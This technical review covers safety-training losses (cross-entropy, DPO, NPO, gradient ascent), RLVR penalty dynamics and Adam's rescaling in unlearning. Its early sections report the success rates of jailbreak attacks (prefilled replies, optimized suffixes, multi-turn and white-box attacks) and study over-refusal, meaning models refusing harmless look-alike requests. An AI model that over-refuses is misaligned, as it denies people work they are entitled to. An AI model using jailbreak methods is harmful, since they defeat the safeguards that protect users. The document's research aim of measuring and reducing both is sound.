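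Each model was trained on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. In the table, "harmful" is the share of harmful replies when an attacker supplies the beginning of the reply, "ability" is accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and "refusals" is the refusal rate on XSTest.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: harmful | Ability | Refusals | Gemma-2-2B: harmful | Ability | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
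| Before | 54.7% | 57.7% | 40.9% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 42.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 7.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 56.4% | 45.6% | 6.0% | 47.8% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 56.5% | 40.7% | 0.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 57.3% | 44.0% | 0.5% | 50.7% | 44.0% |

Cross-entropy on refusals accounted for most of the improvement, and adding NPO helped slightly more. NPO helped more against attacks that add optimized text to a request, where harmful replies from Llama fell from 14.3% with cross-entropy to 9.3% with DOOR. W-DOOR gave extra protection, but models trained with it refused more often on XSTest than before training. None of the methods helped much against attacks spread over several turns. W-DOOR lowered the success rate of these attacks on Llama from 52.1% to 44.7%, a difference of seven conversations out of 94.

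After a harmful beginning to a response, the DPO-trained model gave refusal words an even lower probability than the original model did. Gradient ascent substantially reduced general ability in a partial test, and Zhao and colleagues advise against using it for safety training. Over-refusal often fell over the ten epochs while resistance to attacks improved, so limiting over-refusal doesn't always conflict with resisting attacks.

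### The same models under different losses

Few studies compare over-refusal directly. One of the most useful comparisons is in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, where Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with cross-entropy, DPO and NPO. Their harmless test requests, from the WildJailbreak dataset, look like attempts to trick the model. The conversation score runs from 1 to 10.

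| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered | Conversation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 22.2% | 92.0% | 7.84 | 65.9 |
| Llama, cross-entropy | 1.6% | 90.8% | 6.88 | 66.0 |
| Llama, DPO | 3.1% | 28.4% | 7.54 | 65.3 |
| Llama, NPO | 2.2% | 43.2% | 7.79 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 50.9% | 100.0% | 7.72 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, cross-entropy | 4.7% | 96.8% | 5.98 | 58.5 |
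| Mistral, DPO | 25.6% | 99.6% | 7.57 | 59.2 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.1% | 70.0% | 7.31 | 59.6 |

After DPO, Llama refused most harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, yet its MMLU score hardly changed, so a knowledge test can miss severe over-refusal. Cross-entropy caused little over-refusal in either model but lowered the conversation scores the most. DPO had nearly opposite effects on the two models, so this experiment can't establish a general ranking of the methods. The training settings also differed, with DPO using twice the learning rate of the other two methods and NPO running for 150 steps on Llama but 600 on Mistral.

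The test matters as well. On XSTest, the DPO-trained Llama model still answered 63% of requests, down from 85% before training. However, Zhao and colleagues measured a 41% refusal rate on XSTest for the same model before DPO training. The two teams must have scored the test differently, so their figures are comparable only within each study. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that a DPO-trained version of the same Mistral model refused about 60% of prompts on over-refusal tests, which also suggests that results depend greatly on the data and the test.

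NPO's protection was weaker against attackers with access to the model's internals. On Llama, their attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.1% for attacks through ordinary text. Yousefpour and colleagues' own method, which changes the model's internal activations, reduced the 26.5% to 3.3%, and the model still answered 89% of harmless look-alikes. The good NPO results may also be hard to reproduce. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tried NPO without retained data because of the Yousefpour study, but couldn't make it work well on its tests after much tuning.

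*SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient ascent with refusal training on LLaVA, a model that handles images and text. The 7-billion-parameter version's general score fell from 64.4 to 15.3 with gradient ascent and to 26.1 with gradient ascent plus cross-entropy on retained data, but only to 63.7 with refusal training. All the methods produced refusal rates of 98.6% to 100% on questions from the forget set paired with harmless images. After gradient ascent, however, the model refused none of the harmful queries, so its "refusals" of harmless ones were probably broken output.

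Unlearning something other than unsafe behaviour can also remove refusals. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), gradient ascent made a secret harder to extract from a model but destroyed the refusal behaviour that safety training had added. NPO did less damage but still moved refusals further from those of a model with safety training alone.

None of these comparisons includes unlikelihood training, and none both tests gradient ascent, NPO and DPO together and reports full figures for over-refusal. Unlikelihood training might work well against a harmful answer that the model is likely to give, but its effect on harmless requests is hard to predict because it also penalizes the ordinary words in that answer.

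### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal can occur even when every training label is correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to harmless wording in harmful requests. If a model learns to refuse "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", it may also associate "Can you help me" and "create a video" with refusal.

To test this, the researchers removed the harmful part of each training request. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model without built-in refusals refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After cross-entropy training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. It refused 71% when the researchers mixed in general instructions and gave the harmful examples a weight of 0.2.

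Harmless examples worked much better when they resembled the harmful ones. A model trained with about 22,000 general instructions in the mix refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, while a second model, trained with 248 harmless requests based on the harmful ones, refused 1%. The second model still refused 59% of difficult OR-Bench prompts, up from 17% before training. It also answered 8.0% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 1.4% for the first model. The 96% refusal rate is an extreme result. Zhao and colleagues used only 400 general instructions and saw no rise in over-refusal with cross-entropy, so the starting model and the weighting of the data must matter too.

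Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain the same problem through gradients. Consider a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, and let m be the log-probability of refusing it minus that of the correct answer. A small training step on harmful requests changes m by about

learning rate × g(harmful) · (g(refuse) − g(help))

where g(harmful) is the gradient from the harmful requests, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering the harmless prompt. In Llama 2, the gradients from harmful requests were similar to one another, so they added up. They also resembled g(refuse) more than g(help), which makes the expression positive and pushes the model towards refusing the harmless prompt.

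Shrinking the gradients from harmful requests would weaken this effect but might also weaken the refusals the developer wants. The researchers instead remove the main refusal directions from the gradients for helpful answers and train the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. They report up to a 14% relative improvement in over-refusal compared with the next-best method.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety responses into a refusal statement, such as an apology, and the reasons for it, and finds that the statement is a significant cause of false refusals. OpenAI has moved away from refusal as the main goal of safety training. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), it trained o3 to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking with "safe completions", which focus on whether the answer is safe.

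## Is it safer to penalize mistakes the model has just made itself?

Penalizing mistakes the model has just made is usually safer than penalizing stored text, because once a mistake becomes rare, the model seldom produces it and so it is seldom penalized again. But using fresh samples doesn't correct confident mistakes any faster, and it doesn't rule out collapse. Negative Self-Distillation, for example, trains a model on its own solutions, and the model still collapsed without the method's anchor.

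### Sampled answers and advantages

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each question and the program scores them, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

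If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is what usually happens when the model is confident in a mistake. If it gives the wrong answer "Sydney" with a probability of 0.99, all eight answers will be wrong 92% of the time.

### How sampling changes the push

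In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the push on a sampled token's logit as the advantage times 1 − p. A penalty on one sampled token therefore has the same weight as gradient ascent, but it arrives less often as the token becomes rarer. Suppose the trainer penalizes only "Sydney" and neither rewards nor penalizes any other token. The model writes "Sydney" with probability p, so the average push down is

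p × (1 − p)

In stored data the token comes up every time, whatever its current probability, so the push stays at 1 − p.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Stored data | The model's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | about 1 | 0.000001 |

This average matches the weight of a direct penalty on p, so sampling removes gradient ascent's runaway updates, but updates are still small when p is near 1. GRPO's advantages produce the same pattern with different values. With two possible answers and groups of eight, the average push on the wrong answer is about 0.026 at p = 0.99 and 0.46 at p = 0.5.

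A single penalty can still have a large effect. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears only about once in 1,000 samples, but when it does, the penalty pushes it down at nearly full strength, which can trigger the squeezing effect.

### Protection for ordinary words

Most tokens in a failed answer are sound. Suppose an answer will fail whatever the model writes at one position, and the model writes "capital" there with a probability of 0.99. In 99 of 100 failed answers, the penalty pushes "capital" down by 0.01. In the other, the model writes a different word, and penalizing that word pushes "capital" up by 0.99, so the pushes add up to zero.

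Unlikelihood training on the same samples would push "capital" down by 0.99 in 99 answers and up by only 0.01 in the other. The factor 1 − p therefore protects ordinary words, although it also makes confident mistakes slow to correct. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, likewise credit this factor with preserving grammar and other basic knowledge.

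### Stale answers and clipping

Writing answers takes time, so trainers often make several updates on each batch. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly older model. GRPO compensates by multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio r = p/p(old), where p(old) is the probability the token had when the model wrote it. The average push is then

p(old) × p/p(old) × (1 − p) = p (1 − p)

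which is the same as for fresh samples. The ratio corrects only for the token's own probability, though. The current model might have written something else before that token. A method that reuses old answers without the ratio goes back to a push of 1 − p.

GRPO also clips the ratio. With a limit of 0.2, it drops the gradient of a rewarded token once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and of a penalized token once the ratio falls below 0.8. A rewarded token that started at a probability of 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012, while one that started at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found that most of the tokens clipped in the first ten steps of a run were unlikely ones. Clipping doesn't limit the gradient of a penalized token that has become more likely since the model wrote it. If the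 token is now five times as likely, its gradient is multiplied by five.

### Four kinds of update

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, study which updates raise or lower the entropy of a model's predictions. They compare the sampled token's probability with a threshold, the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens:

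C = Σ p(j)²

The threshold is high when the model is confident and low when it is uncertain. In the earlier example, with Sydney at 0.80, Canberra at 0.15, Melbourne at 0.04 and Perth at 0.01, the threshold C is 0.66, so only Sydney counts as likely. One large gradient-ascent step on Sydney raises the entropy from 0.64 to 0.74, while the same step on Perth lowers it to 0.41.

The researchers then trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each run used only one kind of update.

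| Update | Predicted entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a likely token | falls | stable, but soon stopped improving |
| Reward an unlikely token | rises | collapsed into random text |
| Penalize a likely token | rises | collapsed into random text |
| Penalize an unlikely token | falls | often improved at first, then became repetitive and overconfident |

Measured entropy moved as predicted in all four cases, and again in Qwen3-4B, although the last kind of update didn't make that model collapse right away. The theory's prediction holds for unlikely tokens, at least for small steps. Among likely tokens, it guarantees the direction of the entropy change only for the most likely one. For example, with probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, the second token counts as likely, but penalizing it lowers the entropy slightly.

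Separating the updates may have caused some of the damage. Ordinary words keep their probability only if the trainer penalizes both the likely and the unlikely tokens at a position. If it penalizes only likely tokens, the probability of "capital" falls every time and nothing raises it again. The third run doesn't show that correcting a confident mistake is harmful, because it also penalized every correct, predictable word in the failed answers.

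He et al. provide some support for this explanation. They grouped updates by the entropy of the position rather than by the probability of the sampled token, so each group could include both likely and unlikely tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, penalties at confident positions improved accuracy, though the gains soon levelled off. Penalties at uncertain positions improved accuracy about 1.5 times as fast and reached a higher level.

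Stricter clipping of penalties didn't prevent collapse either. YSS and colleagues tried it on SmolLM3-3B with DAPO, a version of GRPO with separate limits for rises and falls in probability. Entropy rose until training failed, because clipping had mostly removed the penalties on unlikely tokens, which lower entropy, and left the penalties on likely tokens, which raise it.

### Training only on the winners

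When the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B on all the penalties and none of the rewards, it learned quickly but later collapsed. Rewards alone did about as well as DAPO. They therefore propose Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), which keeps GRPO's sampling, ratios and upper clipping limit but ignores every answer whose advantage is zero or negative. If q is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the average update with right-or-wrong rewards is approximately

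(1 − q) × (gradient of q)

so it fades as the model masters the question. Wrong answers still lose probability, because the right ones gain it. If no answer in the group is right, the model gets no update, as with GRPO.

The researchers compared WAPO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of single tokens. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for up to 600 steps on two mathematics datasets and two datasets of questions that require several searches. The table shows the percentage of search questions answered correctly at each run's best checkpoint. An asterisk marks runs that collapsed.

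| Dataset and model | DAPO | GRPO | GSPO | WAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA, Qwen3-4B | –* | 20.7 | 27.6 | 37.4 |
| OTT-QA, SmolLM3-3B | 32.6 | 31.3 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| OTT-QA, Gemma3-4B | 4.7 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 16.6* | 30.7 | 41.3 | 45.8 |
| HotpotQA, SmolLM3-3B | 42.0* | 42.4 | 38.7 | 43.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma3-4B | 19.7* | 21.1 | 24.4 | 34.9 |

WAPO trailed the best method by 0.3 to 3.2 points in all six mathematics comparisons. Qwen3-4B also scored lower on AIME 2025 competition problems after training with WAPO (under 39%) than with GRPO (45%).

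Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, DAPO collapsed six times, GRPO once, and GSPO and WAPO never. GSPO penalizes failed answers, so training could stay stable here even with penalties. Clipping may also have mattered. GSPO's limit was 0.2, while GRPO's was 9.0, which lets ratios rise to 10 and removes the lower limit. The researchers chose each setting because it performed well.

### Training only on the losers

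Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only penalties in one run and only rewards in another. They measured the model's accuracy in a single attempt and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second measure shows whether the model can still find varied solutions.

| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
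|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalties alone improved accuracy almost as much as GRPO without narrowing the range of solutions. The model's entropy stayed close to its starting value, whereas rewards alone quickly reduced it. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem. The mixture in the last row did less well in comparisons that other researchers later compiled, averaging 41.6% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for GRPO.

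Hao and colleagues also found that entropy collapsed when they trained on rewards alone and stayed high when they trained on penalties alone. Entropy collapse means that the model becomes so sure of its wording that it gives nearly identical answers to a question. It then finds few new solutions, and because the answers mostly score alike, the advantages carry little information. Hao and colleagues divide updates into much the same four kinds as YSS and colleagues and make the same predictions. They call the penalty on a likely token "error-correction" because it flattens an overconfident prediction and so counteracts the collapse.

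### Why the results differ

The two groups agree that penalizing likely tokens raises entropy, but they disagree mainly about whether that is good. In ordinary GRPO training, entropy tends to fall towards zero, so raising it somewhat helps. In the single-update runs on SmolLM3-3B, nothing counteracted the increase.

The strength and noise of the updates on stale answers may explain the gap. Their number doesn't, because Zhu and colleagues and YSS and colleagues both appear to have made four updates per batch. Zhu and colleagues' batches contained eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and their learning rate was 0.000001. YSS and colleagues used 256 answers per batch and a learning rate ten times as high, though they trained only a small set of added parameters, for which higher rates are normal. The length of training may also matter. YSS and colleagues' penalties-only run started fast,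 which they regard as consistent with the earlier result, and collapsed later.

The share of failures is another likely cause. In *R³L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models on hard tasks such as navigating websites, where most attempts fail. If a group contains few successes, the training signal does little to move probability from failed answers to good ones, so the probability spreads out and entropy rises. (They call this rise "entropy collapse", a term Hao and colleagues use for a fall.) They multiply the advantages of successful attempts by 3, whereas Zhu and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1. Zhu and colleagues' model could already solve 63% of the MATH test problems in one attempt, so it had good alternatives to its failed answers.

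R³L also trains on attempts that the model rewrote using hints, and it omits the ratio for these because the hints make the ratio unreliable. A penalty on such text has the stored-data weight of 1 − p, which is another reason to keep the successes dominant. According to Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 handles stale failures by ignoring penalized answers that are far from what the current model would produce.

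### A softer limit on stale tokens

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replace clipping with a smooth gate. Their method, SAPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

4σ(τ(r − 1)) × (1 − σ(τ(r − 1)))

where σ is the sigmoid function and the temperature τ sets how fast the gate closes. The gate is 1 when the ratio r is 1 and shrinks in both directions. Penalized tokens get a slightly higher temperature than rewarded ones, 1.05 instead of 1.0, so their gate closes sooner. Gao and colleagues argue that penalties are less stable because they raise the logits of many irrelevant tokens.

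The next table shows the multiplier on a penalized token's basic weight, 1 − p, with the ratio included.

| Method | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data, no ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, limit 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| SAPO, τ = 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.29 |

When a token has become less likely, most of the reduction in its gradient comes from the ratio, and the gate adds little. The gate makes a bigger difference when a penalized token has become much more likely, a case that clipping does not limit.

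Gao and colleagues tested SAPO on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, making four updates per batch of mathematics answers. GSPO and a stabilized version of GRPO collapsed early, while SAPO kept improving for longer and reached higher accuracy. The researchers caution that all the methods may eventually become unstable.

Lowering the temperature for penalties to 0.95 made training much less stable. This is surprising, because the change barely affects the gate. Even for a token that has doubled in probability, the gate is 0.80 at 0.95 and 0.77 at 1.05, and nearly all measured ratios were close to 1. Either very small differences build up over a long run, or chance differences between runs explain part of the result. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) tested other gate shapes and also found that performance was highly sensitive to the temperature.

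### Adjusting the weight of rare tokens

Clipping and gates do nothing if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because every ratio is then 1. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) controls entropy in that setting through surprisal (−log p). When the model's average entropy falls below 0.3, STARE multiplies the advantage of the most surprising 10% of rewarded tokens by 1.1. Otherwise it trains with plain GRPO.

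Such a small change is enough because the effects of the four kinds of update on entropy nearly cancel out. If every sampled token had the same advantage, the average effect would be zero to first order, so only a small imbalance drives the collapse. Without the entropy switch, even a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, and 2 or more made training diverge. With the switch, any value from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target.

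On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an improved version of GRPO reached its best accuracy after about 1,000 steps, with entropy close to zero. STARE kept improving for 5,000 steps and scored 44.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.1% for the improved GRPO. Strengthening the penalties on likely tokens instead helped less, raising the score to 39.6%. With fresh samples and a check on entropy, penalizing likely tokens more heavily did not cause the random collapse that YSS and colleagues saw.

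*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the reverse approach to STARE. It reduces the reward for unexpectedly rare tokens and leaves penalties unchanged. Lou, Xu and colleagues point out that a right answer may contain mistakes that the model later corrects or ignores, and GRPO rewards those too. Their method, TACO, flags a token if its surprisal is well above the entropy at that position. TACO raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks from 40.6% to 43.8%.

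The two methods may both work because they act on different tokens. Many of the words that STARE strengthened, such as "but" and "instead", mark points where the reasoning could change course, and a model is often uncertain there. TACO mainly targets rare tokens at positions where the model is confident, so it handles confident mistakes poorly. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 and "Canberra" 0.005. If it samples "Canberra", the surprisal is 5.3 and the entropy is only 0.06. Unless the trainer sets a very strict threshold, TACO treats the right answer as a probable mistake and reduces its reward.

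### Restoring the push on confident tokens

None of these reinforcement learning methods removes the factor 1 − p, so a penalty on a confident mistake stays weak. Removing it without further information would expose ordinary words to strong penalties, as the example of "capital" showed. Bernoulli on-policy distillation gets that information from a teacher model and pushes only where the student's probability differs from the teacher's. In the earlier example, where the student gives Sydney 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the average push on fresh samples is 0.93, compared with 0.0099 for an ordinary penalty.

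Cao and colleagues also tested a version that drops the factor 1 − p but keeps the usual difference in log-probability between teacher and student. With their main student and teacher, it averaged 49.1% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for the usual loss and 51.8% for the Bernoulli loss, so removing the factor accounted for more than half of the gain. Another version, which evened out the gradient across confidence levels, brought no consistent improvement.

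Despite the stronger gradient, Bernoulli training left the student with fewer tokens above 0.9 probability than any of the other methods did. On one mathematics benchmark, agreement among the student's sampled answers also better predicted whether they were right. The benefit depends on the teacher, however. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the same student gained only 1.0 point over the usual loss, although the Bernoulli loss restored the gradient on confident tokens about as much as it did with the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

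## Does the optimizer undo the scaling?

The optimizer undoes part of the scaling. Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by a measure of its recent size. This cancels any constant factor in a loss. Over thousands of steps, it also cancels much of a gradual decline in gradient size, like the one in negative preference optimization (NPO). It can't cancel differences in scaling between tokens, examples or loss terms, because Adam rescales only the sum of their gradients.

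### How Adam rescales a gradient

The worked runs so far used plain gradient descent, in which a gradient half as large gives a step half as long. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the square of g:

new m = β1 × old m + (1 − β1) × g

new v = β2 × old v + (1 − β2) × g²

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The usual settings are 0.9 for β1, 0.999 for β2 and 10⁻⁸ for ε, which prevents division by zero. (β1 and β2 are unrelated to the β in DPO and NPO.) Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.

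If a trainer multiplies every gradient by 10, m becomes 10 times as large and v 100 times, so √v also grows by a factor of 10 and the step stays the same. According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), the scaling cancels exactly when the scale factor never changes during training and ε is zero.

In DPO, for example, the coefficient β sets how fast the sigmoid weight fades and also multiplies the whole gradient. When Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain stochastic gradient descent, the initial gradient was proportional to β over a twentyfold range. AdamW cancels this factor at the usual β values of 0.01 to 0.2. On one dataset, AdamW's ε would have halved the first steps only at a β of about 0.0000007. The sigmoid weight's fade is not a constant factor, so AdamW doesn't cancel it in the same way.

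### When every step has the same length

If β1, β2 and ε were all zero, Adam would keep no running averages and would divide each gradient by its own absolute value. Every step would then have the size of the learning rate, and only the gradient's sign would matter.

In the earlier example with two possible answers, the wrong answer starts at a probability of 99% and a logit of 4.6. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient ascent and unlikelihood would both lower that logit by 0.1 per step, because the gradient weight would make no difference with one example and one logit. The wrong answer's probability would fall to 50% after 46 steps and 1% after 92, and its logit would reach −95.4 after 1,000. Gradient ascent would no longer start slowly, and unlikelihood would no longer slow down after the correction.

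### What Adam remembers

Real Adam lies between this case and plain gradient descent. With the usual settings, m reflects roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been constant for a long time, then changes to a new value and stays there. The table shows the length of Adam's steps after the change, as a multiple of the learning rate.

| Change in the gradient | After 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
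|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Rises tenfold | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Plain gradient descent would give 0.1 and 10 throughout, and steps of equal length would give 1. Adam therefore preserves a fade in the gradients for hundreds of steps, then gradually undoes it. It also lengthens the steps for a while when gradients grow, as they do in gradient ascent once the unwanted answer starts to lose probability.

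In *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of Adam's update depends on changes in gradient size. They trained a small network to recognize digits and looked at parameters whose gradients had kept the same sign for 1,000 steps. With the usual settings, the sign accounted for 42% of the update, and the mismatch between Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square accounted for 45%. When both averages had a short memory (β₁ = β₂ = 0.9), the sign accounted for 98%.

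The long memory can also slow training. A single very large gradient stays in v for about 1,000 steps and shortens every step in that time. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, proves that a longer memory can slow progress on a simple problem with rare large gradients. A version of Adam without the memory does better. In unlearning, one batch with an unusually large forget gradient could shorten later steps, including those that repair retained knowledge.

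### One example to forget and one to keep

Adam rescales the sum of the gradients in a batch, so the gradient weights still determine how much each example contributes. Suppose the model should forget "Sydney" as the capital of Australia but keep it as the capital of New South Wales, and one shared parameter raises Sydney's logit equally in both contexts. Cross-entropy on the New South Wales example pushes this parameter up with a weight of 1 − p, and the forget loss on the Australia example pushes it down.

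The table shows the sum of the two pushes at an early and a late stage. Early on, the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 in the example to forget and 0.90 in the example to keep. Later, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.50, so the model has forgotten the unwanted answer but also damaged the one it should keep.

| Forget loss | Early sum | Late sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.10 − 0.01 = +0.09 | 0.50 − 0.99 = −0.49 |
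| NPO, β = 1 | 0.10 − 0.01 = +0.09 | 0.50 − 0.02 = +0.48 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89 | 0.50 − 0.01 = +0.49 |

If every step had the same length, only the signs in this table would matter. Early on, unlikelihood would lower the shared parameter, while under gradient ascent and NPO the retain loss would determine its direction. Later, the retained answer could recover under NPO and unlikelihood, but gradient ascent would keep damaging it. Multiplying only one of the losses by 10 could reverse a sign, though multiplying both would have no effect.

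A real model also has parameters that affect only the answer about Australia. Gradient ascent's push on them is only 0.01 at first, but Adam still gives them steps of roughly full length. This probably explains why gradient ascent can work within a few steps in practice, even though it starts very slowly under plain gradient descent.

A retain loss can stop gradient ascent from moving the shared parameter, but it leaves the retained answer's probability below 1. Once the unwanted answer is very unlikely, gradient ascent pushes down with a weight of nearly 1. If the retain loss has a coefficient c, the two pushes balance when c(1 − p) = 1, where p is the probability of the retained answer. At that point, p is 50% when c is 2 and 80% when c is 5. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) also finds that a retain loss holds gradient ascent at a balance point. Without a retain loss, the loss on retained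 data exploded within tens of steps.

### Why NPO stayed steadier with AdamW

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues on NPO's slower drift covers the case where nothing rescales the fading weight, so it can't by itself explain why NPO was also steadier in their language-model runs, which used AdamW.

The length of the runs probably matters most. Forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors meant ten passes over 400 examples in batches of 32, or about 125 steps. AdamW averages squared gradients over a much longer period, about 1,000 steps, assuming the usual β2. If a gradient stays at 1 for 60 steps and at 0.1 for the next 65, the last step is still only about 15% as long as a full one. AdamW therefore largely preserved the fade in NPO's gradients, which gradient ascent lacks.

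NPO also gives less weight to the forget examples that have already lost the most probability. When training includes a retain loss, the retained data gain more influence on the update as the forget gradient shrinks, as in the Sydney example. But this can't be the whole explanation, since NPO was steadier than gradient ascent even without a retain loss. Zhang and colleagues did not compare optimizers on the language models, so their experiments can't separate these causes.

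In much longer runs, Adam would undo more of the fade. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, study losses that shrink exponentially as a classifier's scores improve, as NPO's does in the two-answer example. They prove that under Adam, with a constant or slowly decaying learning rate, the loss of a deep network eventually falls at a rate set mainly by β2. With β2 = 0.999, the loss falls by about 0.05% per step. For NPO with β = 1, the wrong answer's logit then falls by about 0.0005 per step, so it drifts linearly rather than logarithmically, as it does under plain gradient descent. This is still 200 times slower than the 0.1 per step in the equal-length example. The proof assumes full-batch training, an ε of zero and a network that fits all its training data.

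### How heavily to weight the retain loss

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient of the retain loss from 0 to 5 while training a model with NPO to forget 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. Model utility rose as the coefficient increased. Forget quality (similarity to a retrained model) rose until the coefficient reached 2, then fell as it increased towards 5.

They suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, as in a retrained model. They attribute the later fall to the shrinking relative size of the NPO term. AdamW makes this trade-off sharper. Under plain gradient descent, a larger retain coefficient increases the retain term's contribution to the update without reducing the forget term's. Under AdamW, the total step stays about the same length, so a larger coefficient reduces the forget term's share of it. If both gradients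 were equally large, that share would be a third at a coefficient of 2 and a sixth at 5.

The best coefficient also depends on how much the model must forget. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 5 to forget half the data and 12 to forget 90%, with the NPO coefficient fixed at 1.

### Rescaling each loss separately

Some methods replace this tuning by rescaling the two gradients before adding them. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) divides the forget and retain gradients by their lengths so that neither dominates. A small enough plain gradient step then raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retained data, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Adam can break this guarantee because it rescales each parameter's update separately. On TOFU, the method gave a Llama 2 model 40% higher utility at a similar level of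 forgetting. However, the rescaled forget gradient stays the same length even after the model has forgotten the data.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) deliberately removes the fade by rescaling gradients to a constant length, because they shrank late in unlearning and slowed progress. To protect other knowledge, it blocks every parameter change that would harm performance on the retained data. For image generators, *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) instead holds the forget gradient at about 10% of the retain gradient's length.

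*DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025) uses a separate optimizer for each loss. When an image classifier was trained to forget a random tenth of its training photographs, the forget gradients were much larger and more variable than the retain gradients. Adam gave steadier results than stochastic gradient descent across five forget sets, but its results still differed from those of a retrained model. Keeping separate running averages improved both stability and forgetting.

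Separate optimizers weaken the effect of a fading loss on the balance between forgetting and retaining, because each one rescales its own gradient. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, add an explicit stopping rule. The trainer sets a target for the loss on the forget set, and a multiplier λ controls the forget updates:

new λ = max(0, old λ + μ × (target − forget loss))

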